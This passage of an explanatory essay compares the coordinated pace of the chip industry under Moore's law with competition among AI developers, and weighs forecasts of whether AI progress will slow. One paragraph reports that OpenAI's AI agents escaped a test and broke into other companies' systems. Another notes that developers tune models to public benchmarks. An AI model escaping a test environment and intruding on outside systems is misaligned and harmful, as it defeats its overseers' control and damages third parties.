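Here λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ can't go below 0.25. The best older machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, had a limit of 36 nanometres. Finer patterns needed several exposures per layer, which added cost and errors. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which lowers the limit to about 10 nanometres even with an NA of 0.33. Samsung and TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, began using it in mass production around 2019.

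Each technique removed one obstacle and allowed a few more generations of chips, like the successive S-curves in the earlier worked example. Extreme ultraviolet lithography came more than a decade later than its developers had planned, but the transistor count kept rising in the meantime because engineers got more out of the older machines.

### Why firms needed a common date

Different companies make the lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, inspection tools, pure materials and design software that a new generation of chips requires. Each must start work years ahead, and its product is worth little until the others are ready. A supplier that finishes two years early has to wait for sales, and one that finishes two years late may miss the generation altogether. Chip manufacturers face the same risk with their factories. According to a white paper by ICLE, a law and economics research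 centre, they must guess how much capacity to build for markets that may not exist yet, and a wrong guess can leave them with an expensive, idle plant.

The difficulty grows with the number of parts. Suppose a generation needs progress in 11 areas, and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all 11 are ready on time is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%.

With a shared date, every firm knows what the others will need and when. A coatings supplier can develop a product for the light source that factories will be using in three years, and the lithography company can expect coatings that work with its machine. Enough firms have to believe in the date to invest, but it doesn't have to be the best possible one.

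Rivalry between the chip manufacturers also held them to the timetable. According to Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, firms didn't follow Moore's schedule because it necessarily maximised their profits. They followed it because they expected their competitors to. The reasoning can be put as a simple condition. If a firm would save c by delaying, but would lose L if its rivals went ahead without it, it should keep to the schedule whenever

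q × L > c

where q is the probability that the rivals keep to it. If a delay would save $200 million and falling behind would cost $2 billion, even a 10% chance is enough to make delay no better than going ahead. Every firm that keeps to the schedule also gives the others a reason to raise their estimate of q, so the expectation sustains itself.

Intel had a particular interest in spreading that expectation. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that Moore used the law to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry.

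### The roadmap

From the late 1980s, American firms turned this informal timetable into a written one. They were losing ground to Japanese manufacturers, so in 1987 they set up SEMATECH, a research consortium for which the US Defense Department paid half the cost. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes a planning meeting that followed in Texas in November 1992, with about 200 people from companies, universities and government, and Moore as general chair. They divided into 11 working groups, on subjects such as lithography, packaging and chip design, and agreed on what each field would have to deliver over the next 15 years.

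| Target | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature, in micrometres | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Capacity of a memory chip | 16 Mb | 64 Mb | 256 Mb | 1 Gb | 4 Gb | 16 Gb |
| Area of a memory chip, in mm² | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Processing cost per cm² of silicon | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

The table divides one general expectation into separate tasks. Memory capacity was to quadruple between 1992 and 1995. Smaller features would double the density, and a larger chip would add another factor of 1.5. Together these give about 3.1, so the designers had to gain the remaining factor of 1.3 by making each memory cell more compact. The groups also set budgets, such as limiting lithography to 35% of the processing cost. If every target was met, the processing cost of a bit of memory would fall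 about 150-fold in 15 years, or 29% a year.

The planners fixed the dates without knowing how the industry would meet them. An early SEMATECH workshop considered X-ray lithography for the 0.35-micrometre generation. Manufacturers instead extended the use of their existing light source, a decision they made only in 1994, a year before the target date. According to Flamm, the roadmap process identified likely "showstoppers", missing technologies that could delay everything else, so that firms could put more research into them. Later editions of the roadmap coloured each target by whether anyone knew how to meet it in manufacturing, and most targets for distant years were red, meaning there was no known solution.

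When the planners updated the roadmap in 1994, many experts doubted that the pace of Moore's law could last another 15 years. Spencer and Seidel report that the coordinating committee still used it as the default assumption, because "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon."

Around 1992, SEMATECH also set out to shorten the time between chip generations from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still used a three-year cycle, but the 0.25-micrometre generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year cycle. If each generation doubles chip density, the shorter cycle raises its annual growth from 26% to 41%. Japanese, Korean, Taiwanese and European industry associations then joined, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its American organisers could do this legally because a law from the 1980s gave registered research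 consortia limited protection from antitrust claims.

Some firms soon wanted to slow down to recover their costs, and roadmaps repeatedly projected a return to three-year cycles in later years. But when Flamm wrote in 2009, the industry had mostly not slowed down. A company that slowed down could lose heavily if its competitors didn't, and gained no advantage if they did. Flamm knew of no other global high-technology industry whose main producers all coordinated in such detail. AI developers publish no comparable joint roadmap.

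### The rising cost of each doubling

Steady progress in chips took ever more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth in transistor counts with the research behind it. They collected the research budgets of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment manufacturers and divided the spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then calculated

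research productivity = growth rate of transistor count / effective number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by about 35% a year, doubling every two years. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while this growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Those 43 years included about 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took, on average, about 14% more researchers than the one before.

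The exact figure depends on which research one counts. Large companies such as IBM and Samsung work on many things besides chips, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of their research spending was related to chips. Their narrowest industry-wide measure gives an eightfold increase and their broadest gives a 26-fold increase, or between 10% and 16% more researchers per doubling. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, but that is misleading because Intel was a start-up in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

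Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate instead of measuring it for each period. If progress slowed in some years, research productivity fell even further than they estimated. More seriously, the study can't show why firms kept raising their budgets. They may have done so to meet the shared schedule, or because a growing market made more research profitable.

Factories became more expensive too. In the mid-1980s Intel gave up making memory chips, partly because staying in the business would have required $400 million of new facilities. By 2002, Tuomi notes, a new factory cost $2 billion. Under a rule of thumb known as Rock's law, the cost of a factory doubles about every four years. According to Spencer and Seidel, chip sales grew by a little over 15% a year for several decades, which means they doubled about every five years. At those rates, the cost of a factory would grow 32-fold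 in 20 years and sales only about 16-fold, so the same share of sales would pay for half as many new factories.

This means that the cost of keeping up, c in the condition q × L > c, kept growing. Once c exceeds L, the loss from falling behind, a firm should drop out even if it is certain its rivals will go on. Most chip manufacturers did stop developing the most advanced generations, and by the early 2020s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing to make leading processors.

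### How the roadmap ended

*The chips are down for Moore's law* (Nature, February 2016) reported that the industry would soon abandon its pursuit of the law. The last international roadmap, published that summer, predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because going further would no longer make economic sense, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). MIT Technology Review also reported that Intel had already postponed its next generation from 2016 to late 2017 and decided to leave longer gaps between later ones. A broader roadmap replaced the international one, covering whole computing systems as well as the devices inside them.

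The forecast for 2021 was too pessimistic. TSMC and Samsung went on to introduce several denser generations, although generation names such as "3 nanometres" no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor. Progress was slower and more expensive than before, but it didn't need an industry-wide roadmap. With so few manufacturers left, each could probably settle its timetable directly with its main suppliers.

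### Was Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy?

Tuomi argued in 2002 that Moore's law had never been valid, and he rejected the common claim that it came true because the industry believed in it. One of his objections is that the law's meaning kept changing. In 1965 Moore was describing the chips with the lowest cost per component, in 1975 he was describing the most complex chips, and later writers applied the law to processing power or the price of computing. The doubling time also varied. Over ten years, doubling every year gives a 1,024-fold increase, every 18 months about 100-fold, every two years 32-fold, and every three years only tenfold. With so many versions of the law, almost any rapid progress could count as confirming it.

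Some of the evidence was weak even for the original version of Moore's law. In 1975, Moore cited a 16,384-bit memory chip to show that his forecast of 65,000 components had come true, but Intel sold that chip for only a few months. Tuomi says Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components on his chart but treated it as having 64,000 in his calculation.

Tuomi also checked Intel's processors. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, with a lot of variation, then roughly every 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and only every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Transistor counts jumped at the end of the 1990s, when Intel moved memory from separate chips onto the processor. One Celeron from June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million, with all the extra transistors in memory.

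Yet on average, the same data match Moore's revised figure almost exactly. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months. Tuomi is right that the 18-month version of the law was wrong and that progress was uneven, with bursts and lulls like those in the earlier example. But he goes too far in saying the law was never valid, because the 1975 version described the long-run average well.

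Tuomi's criticism of the definition also does little to weaken the coordination argument. Suppliers need to agree on the date of the next generation, and they can do that without an accurate law. His own explanation is that new uses kept appearing just when the industry needed them: calculators, then personal computers, then the internet. More demanding software also gave customers a reason to buy faster machines. Expectations weren't enough when demand fell short. Manufacturers expanded quickly in 1983 to meet their customers' forecasts, but demand was about a third of what those customers had predicted. Prices collapsed, and Moore recalled shutting about a dozen factories and cutting a third of the workforce.

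The timing gives mixed support to the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Belief in the law can't have started the trend, because component counts had already doubled yearly for six years when Moore wrote his article, and nobody called it a law until about a decade later. The roadmap can't explain the progress before 1992 either. The best evidence that a shared target can change the pace is the move from three-year to two-year generations in the 1990s, which followed a deliberate plan. But Flamm acknowledges that intensifying worldwide competition also helped. He isn't a neutral judge either, because he helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms.

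Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. He attributes about half of the decline in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the shorter cycle. The shorter cycle therefore accounts for only roughly 8% to 17% of the total decline in those years. This estimate leaves out some of the benefit, since smaller transistors also made chips faster.

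A shared target wasn't enough to keep clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs through per second, rising at its old rate. Clock speed rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years, and customers had come to expect the increases. The 1992 roadmap's targets included rising chip frequencies and falling voltages. But clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 billion in the first half of the 2000s, because voltages had stopped falling and faster chips would have overheated. At the old rate, they would have exceeded 40 billion by 2010. Every manufacturer still wanted higher speeds and had rivals to beat, but none could prevent the overheating at a price customers would pay.

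Transistor counts kept rising through the same years, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Two cores can do twice as much work, but only if a programmer can divide the task between them, which is often difficult. The decline in microprocessor prices slowed sharply between 2003 and 2005 before recovering. Flamm expected the difficulty of writing software for many cores to become a growing constraint. The speed of a single program improved much more slowly than before, even though the number of transistors per chip kept growing at nearly the same rate.

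## Do competition and a shared expected pace keep AI on trend?

AI developers have no joint roadmap like the one chip manufacturers followed, but competition between them could still make progress steadier in four ways. Developers spend more to avoid falling behind. Techniques spread, so a breakthrough at one company soon helps the others. Each developer works on several techniques at once, so a single failure sets it back less. Companies release models at different times, which divides progress into smaller steps. The first three can affect progress itself, while release timing mostly affects how smooth it looks.

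### Spending to keep up

A developer with far less computing power than its rivals has few ways to make up the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A smaller company can try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Epoch AI thinks these approaches narrow a tenfold gap but probably don't close it. The loss from falling behind, L, is therefore large. Under the condition that kept chip manufacturers on schedule, q × L > c, a large L makes spending worthwhile even if rivals are only fairly likely to do the same.

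Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, growing about 50% a year, in line with an earlier projection. This increase doesn't show that rivalry was the cause, because demand for AI output also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which would give a company reason to build data centers even without competitors.

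Money doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier either. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Google DeepMind, Meta and the makers of Grok have regularly fallen behind Chinese developers while spending more. Patel thinks the scarce resource is talent. Competition also gives companies no particular reason to increase their spending at a steady rate. Spending can speed up suddenly, or slow down when the weaker companies run out of money.

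### How quickly techniques spread

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of its reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that R1 initially trailed o1 by 12 points on a scale where the best result on each test counts as 100. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview, but by then OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had advanced the frontier. In the period of coding agents that followed, open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2.

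Part of this speed may come from knowing that a technique has worked for another developer, since others can then put serious effort into it without fearing that it leads nowhere. Researchers also talk to one another and change employers. In an example Epoch AI gives from biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a developer that understood a new technique on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run.

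Distillation is another shortcut. Epoch AI's rough guess is that it can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold. Developers have used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1's reasoning into smaller models, and Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. The leaders can also learn from what DeepSeek publishes, including the method of comparing answers within a group that it used to train R1.

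Several groups have estimated how long ago the best closed models matched today's best open-weight models. Epoch AI did this in May 2026 with its capability index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give figures for hacking skills, and Lambert (2026) uses general indices in *Podcast #21*.

| Source | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
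| Epoch AI, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lambert, Chinese models | December 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Lambert, earlier American models | December 2026 | 8 to 9 months |

The first figure depends on a lenient rule that treats an open-weight model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. The figure also relies on public benchmarks, which understate the gap by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models*. It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four, while AISI's figure for hacking fell from its earlier range of 6 to 10 months.

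These lags matter for the trend because they suggest how long the frontier would stand still if the leaders stopped. If the next developer needed ℓ months to pass the leader's best model, and the time horizon normally doubled every T months, the horizon would end up smaller than on the old trend by a factor of

2^(ℓ/T)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lag is a factor of 2.2 and an eight-month lag is a factor of 4.7. The other closed developers are often closer than this to the leader, so the failure of one company would usually set progress back less.

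However, the published lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if the follower keeps improving as fast as the leader did. A follower that learns by copying would probably slow down once there was nothing new to copy, so the formula may understate the loss.

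Developers also try to stop techniques from spreading. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research. METR quotes the company's reason, which was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same argument publicly. If the reason is sincere, Anthropic has knowledge that its rivals don't have yet and believes they could use it quickly. That supports the idea that techniques are easy to copy, but it also shows that breakthroughs don't spread immediately. Outsiders can't judge how much the hidden details would have helped anyone.

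### Several bets at once

Suppose a technique has a 25% chance of paying off within a year. A developer that works on n such techniques, each independent of the others, has this chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.75^n

If each technique has an independent 25% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 68% with four techniques and 90% with eight. The same holds for an industry in which different companies back different ideas.

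The past few years fit this picture fairly well. Cloutier and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as mainly cheaper, faster versions of GPT-4, released while OpenAI was already working on reasoning. By mid-2024 every major developer was publishing research on using more computation per answer. OpenAI and Google then competed for the top scores on reasoning tests, while Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, which became the next large source of progress. Meta's Llama 4 was a setback for open-weight models in 2025, but other companies' models continued to advance the state of the art.

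Variety among developers may matter more than variety within one company. Epoch AI suggests that companies with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could greatly reduce how much they need, while a leading developer loses far more if an experiment fails in a very large training run. Still, many of the most important innovations, including modern language models built on Transformers and the first reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute.

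The bets are also far from independent. Developers read the same papers, hire from one another and buy similar chips, so they can all neglect the same idea. Cloutier and colleagues think the frontier rose little above GPT-4 between its release in March 2023 and o1-preview in September 2024. If so, research on several techniques didn't prevent an 18-month lull. Fewer companies were close to the frontier then, as one would expect if competition helps. But the faster growth since then also coincided with reasoning training, and one change of pace isn't enough evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

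### Staggered releases

Release timing is the easiest of the four mechanisms to quantify. Suppose every developer's underlying capability doubles every seven months, and each developer releases a model every six months. With one developer, each release multiplies frontier capability by 2^(6/7), or about 1.81. If four equally good developers take turns, a release comes every 1.5 months and multiplies frontier capability by 2^(1.5/7), or about 1.16. Four of these smaller steps multiply it by about 1.81, so growth over six months is the same in both cases.

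| Developers taking turns | Time between releases | Step, 7-month doubling | Step, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 1.81-fold | 3.17-fold |
| 2 | 3 months | 1.35-fold | 1.78-fold |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 1.16-fold | 1.33-fold |

Taking turns also reduces the effect of a failure. If one of four developers misses its turn, the gap between frontier advances grows from six weeks to three months, and the next step is 1.35-fold. If a lone developer's model fails, the gap is a year and the next step is 3.3-fold.

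Frontier releases have become much more frequent. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average time between them fell from 213 days before reasoning models to 120 days in the reasoning period and 51 days in the period of coding agents, when OpenAI and Anthropic led. A seven-month doubling time allows a full doubling in 213 days, while a 3.6-month doubling time allows a 1.4-fold gain in 51 days, so the typical step has become smaller even though progress has become faster.

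The calculation assumes that the developers are almost level. If one is always well ahead, only its own releases set records. It also assumes that companies release models soon after training them, but GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming its training ended in mid-February 2026. Each delay was about as long as one doubling at the growth rates of the time. A company with a trained model still unreleased has some freedom to bring the release forward when a rival announces something better.

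### Does AI have a coordinating pace?

To keep a shared pace, firms need a common target to plan around as well as competition. Scaling laws could provide one, since they let a developer predict the loss that a larger training run will reach. But they don't include dates, so a company has to combine them with the delivery dates of its chips to get a timetable.

METR's chart is a weaker candidate for a shared expected pace. The trend had already run for six years when METR published it in March 2025, so the chart can't have caused it. Developers then improved roughly twice as fast as the published pace of one doubling every seven months. The chip industry also shortened its cycle, from three years to two, but it planned that change through a common roadmap, and AI developers made no comparable decision. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, as Brinsa describes, but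 tracking a trend doesn't commit a company to meeting it. There is no public evidence that any large developer sets its research budget to keep up with METR's trend.

Public timetables for AI models are rare. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced goals of an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, but OpenAI's competitors never agreed to these goals. When Nvidia announced in December 2026 that its Nemotron 4 Super model would arrive in early 2027, Lambert sympathised with the researchers, because "nobody wants their foundation model to be pre-announced." Chip suppliers in the 1990s, by contrast, needed such dates to plan their own work.

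AI also lacks an agreed unit. Transistors per chip meant roughly the same thing to every manufacturer, whereas AI developers can choose among time horizons, capability indices and hundreds of benchmarks. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure on 22 November 2026. His choice was perplexity, which is

perplexity = e^L

where L is the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is cheap to measure and never reaches a maximum score in the way a benchmark does. However, like any measure of text prediction, it would miss much of what reinforcement learning adds. Models that divide text into tokens differently would also need a correction before anyone could compare them.

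Orders for chips and data centers come closest to following a shared expected pace. A large data center takes years to plan and build, and its owner, the chip designer, the chip manufacturer and the electricity supplier all need similar expectations about demand. Nvidia helps by announcing its roughly annual chip generations years ahead. Epoch AI's projection of capital spending came true, which suggests that this side of the industry is fairly predictable. But these commitments determine only how much compute will be available, not how capable the resulting models will be or how much progress will come from better methods.

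A shared expected pace also works differently in chipmaking and AI. Chip suppliers gained little by finishing early, so a common target date held back fast suppliers as well as pushing slow ones. An AI developer that gets ahead of schedule can start selling its model immediately, so any expected pace in AI is closer to a minimum. It could help explain why progress hasn't stalled, but it doesn't explain why progress would stay on a particular trend line.

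### How competition can hold progress back

Competitors repeat one another's work. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying the leaders has not spared them the experiments needed to find out what works. If four companies each spend the same amount to discover the same secret technique, three-quarters of the spending yields nothing new for the industry. Some of this duplication is unavoidable when companies make several independent attempts, any of which might succeed where the others fail.

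Competition also rewards high benchmark scores, because customers and investors can easily compare them. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can raise their scores by creating training tasks that closely imitate a public test. GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 in their own tests, but they say most experts date the start of useful agents to Opus 4.5 because it was more reliable in practice. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. Competing on benchmark scores makes measured progress faster than progress in ordinary use.

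Economists have found no general rule about whether competition speeds up innovation. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four co-authors reported that patenting in British industries was highest at a moderate level of competition. They argued that firms close to their rivals innovate to get ahead, while intense competition discourages firms that are far behind. In the chip industry, Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated in 2011 that processor quality would have improved 4.2% faster if Intel had not had to compete with AMD, although customers would have paid higher prices. Leading AI developers are close rivals, which by Aghion's reasoning should favour innovation, but none of this research is about an industry that changes as quickly as AI.

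### Calls to slow down

In 2026 AI developers began asking for a slower pace. In June Anthropic said it would support a pause if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). It conceded that stopping alone would mostly give the lead to developers that continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The same week, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's view that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

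Pressure for a slowdown grew in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause training, and that Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government in an open letter to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

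Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on limits among developers in democratic countries, and then attempting global coordination. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. He noted that some forms of industry-wide coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

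In the prisoner's dilemma of Axios's headline, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. The chip manufacturers' condition, q × L > c, describes much the same problem. Here c is what a developer would gain from slowing down, such as more time to make a model safe, and q is the chance that its rivals carry on. Evaluators who could confirm that every company was keeping its promises would lower q. Companies could then keep to a slower pace because they expected their rivals to, just as they now keep to a fast one.

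On 30 November Anthropic slowed down unilaterally. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. The company also adopted a trial rule to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and over 100 staff were moving to safety work.

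At a doubling time of 3.6 months, six weeks of progress is a factor of about 1.3. If Anthropic were the only developer, this delay would set the frontier back by at most that much, and the setback will be smaller if a rival releases a better model in the meantime. A single delay shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A waiting period for every new model could lower the slope, and according to InfoQ, Amodei wants the law to require one of 60 to 90 days at first. It is hard to calculate how much that would slow progress, because people and older models could continue the research.

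Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, in Scientific American, quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think the company's June appeal was genuine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to lead the field, Anthropic induces others to race too. Amodei (2026) partly agrees, admitting in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

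The delays are better evidence than the statements because developers had to give something up to make them. They show that budgets and technical limits don't completely determine a developer's pace, and that it can choose its own, at least for a few weeks. They also suggest that a short delay carries less commercial risk than Anthropic's June argument implied. No company has tested a long delay, and a single developer's choice has little effect on the frontier while others are only months behind. Anthropic announced its delay ten days after METR published its estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time, so any effect would first appear in models released in 2027.

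## When should a forecaster expect the trend to bend?

The trend could bend down if its inputs run short or the next important technique comes late. It could bend up if AI systems take over enough of the research to speed it up. Forecasters predicted bends in both directions during 2026, and some of those predictions can already be checked against later models.

### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

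In February 2026 Ge and colleagues, whose theorem describes a fixed list of techniques running out, argued that METR's data fitted a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted a single S-curve to their time horizons:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and the best models that summer had horizons of about two hours, so the fitted ceiling was about four hours at most.

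Ge and colleagues judged their S-curve by how closely it matched the same 15 models they had used to fit it. An S-curve has one more adjustable number than an exponential and looks just like one when its ceiling is very high, so it will match the data at least as well whether or not growth is slowing. They acknowledge this problem and say they had too few models to avoid it. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves avoided it by scoring each curve on models released after those used to fit it.

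The S-curve fit also minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, measured in minutes, whereas METR minimises the error in its logarithm. The newest models have the longest horizons, so they almost entirely determine a fit in minutes. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% gives a squared error of about 188, while estimating GPT-2's 2 seconds as a full minute, a 30-fold error, gives less than 1. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 error would count more than a thousand times as much as the GPT-5 error. The S-curve therefore mainly describes a handful of models from 2024 and 2025. Its much smaller error in minutes is no reason to prefer it to METR's line, which was not fitted to minimise that error.

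Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 but wasn't among the 15 models. Its horizon on METR's original tasks was 289 minutes, already above the fitted ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also made a less pessimistic forecast, using a two-part equation that separates a model's basic ability from its reasoning. It put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by that July. Reasoning's contribution could at most double after its inflection point, so the forecast left little room for horizons beyond about 14 hours. METR's figure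 for GPT-6 Astra in November was about 40 hours.

Those results rule out the predicted dates for a plateau, but one could still come later. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than offer a firm forecast of their own. They were right that the data alone couldn't show whether the trend would level off.

### How long does an unexplained trend last?

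Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed cases where people predicted too early that a trend would level off. In two of them, United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten out, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected growth in solar power to stop. He chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so the list can't show how often such forecasts are wrong. It does show that knowing a trend must end someday is little help in predicting when.

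Alexander's suggestion for someone who knows nothing about the causes is Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Suppose we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend is t years old, it will last at least s more years only if that share is no more than t/(t + s), so

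chance of lasting at least s more years = t / (t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made the trend seven years old when he wrote. Its chance of lasting two more years was 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of an earlier end. The chance of lasting another seven years was exactly half. (He describes seven years as the average, but it is the median. The formula gives such weight to extremely long lives that the average is infinite.)

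The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander explains that a trend's age is measured from its last change of shape, and the pace of AI progress changed when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Counting from the release of o1-preview in September 2024, the current trend was a little over two years old in December 2026, so the rule gives a 47% chance that it will change within two more years. The rule doesn't predict the direction of the change, and the last one was upward.

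A bigger difficulty is that Lindy's law makes a trend look safer as it ages. It gives a two-year-old trend a 33% chance of ending within a year, and a seven-year-old trend a 12.5% chance. That makes sense if age is our only evidence of how robust a trend is. But each year of growth in spending on training compute makes the next one harder to afford. At the 2.6-fold annual growth Redwood Research reported, spending would be about seven times as high after two years and 800 times as high after seven. Investors might fund the first increase, but the second is very hard to imagine.

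Alexander accepts that a good model of the causes should replace Lindy's law. For AI, a forecaster can estimate the growth of spending and chip production directly, and construction already under way makes the next year or two fairly predictable. It is much harder to predict how long researchers will keep finding new techniques. Lindy's law is a reasonable starting point for that question, but it isn't a good reason to expect compute to keep growing at its present rate until 2033.

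### How often other technologies jumped

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly amounted to more than a century of progress. One was the invention of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

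| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one clear jump of over 100 years | 32% |
| Such jumps per trend per year | 0.1% |
| Share of all progress that came from them | 14% |
| Trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once | 15 of 38 |

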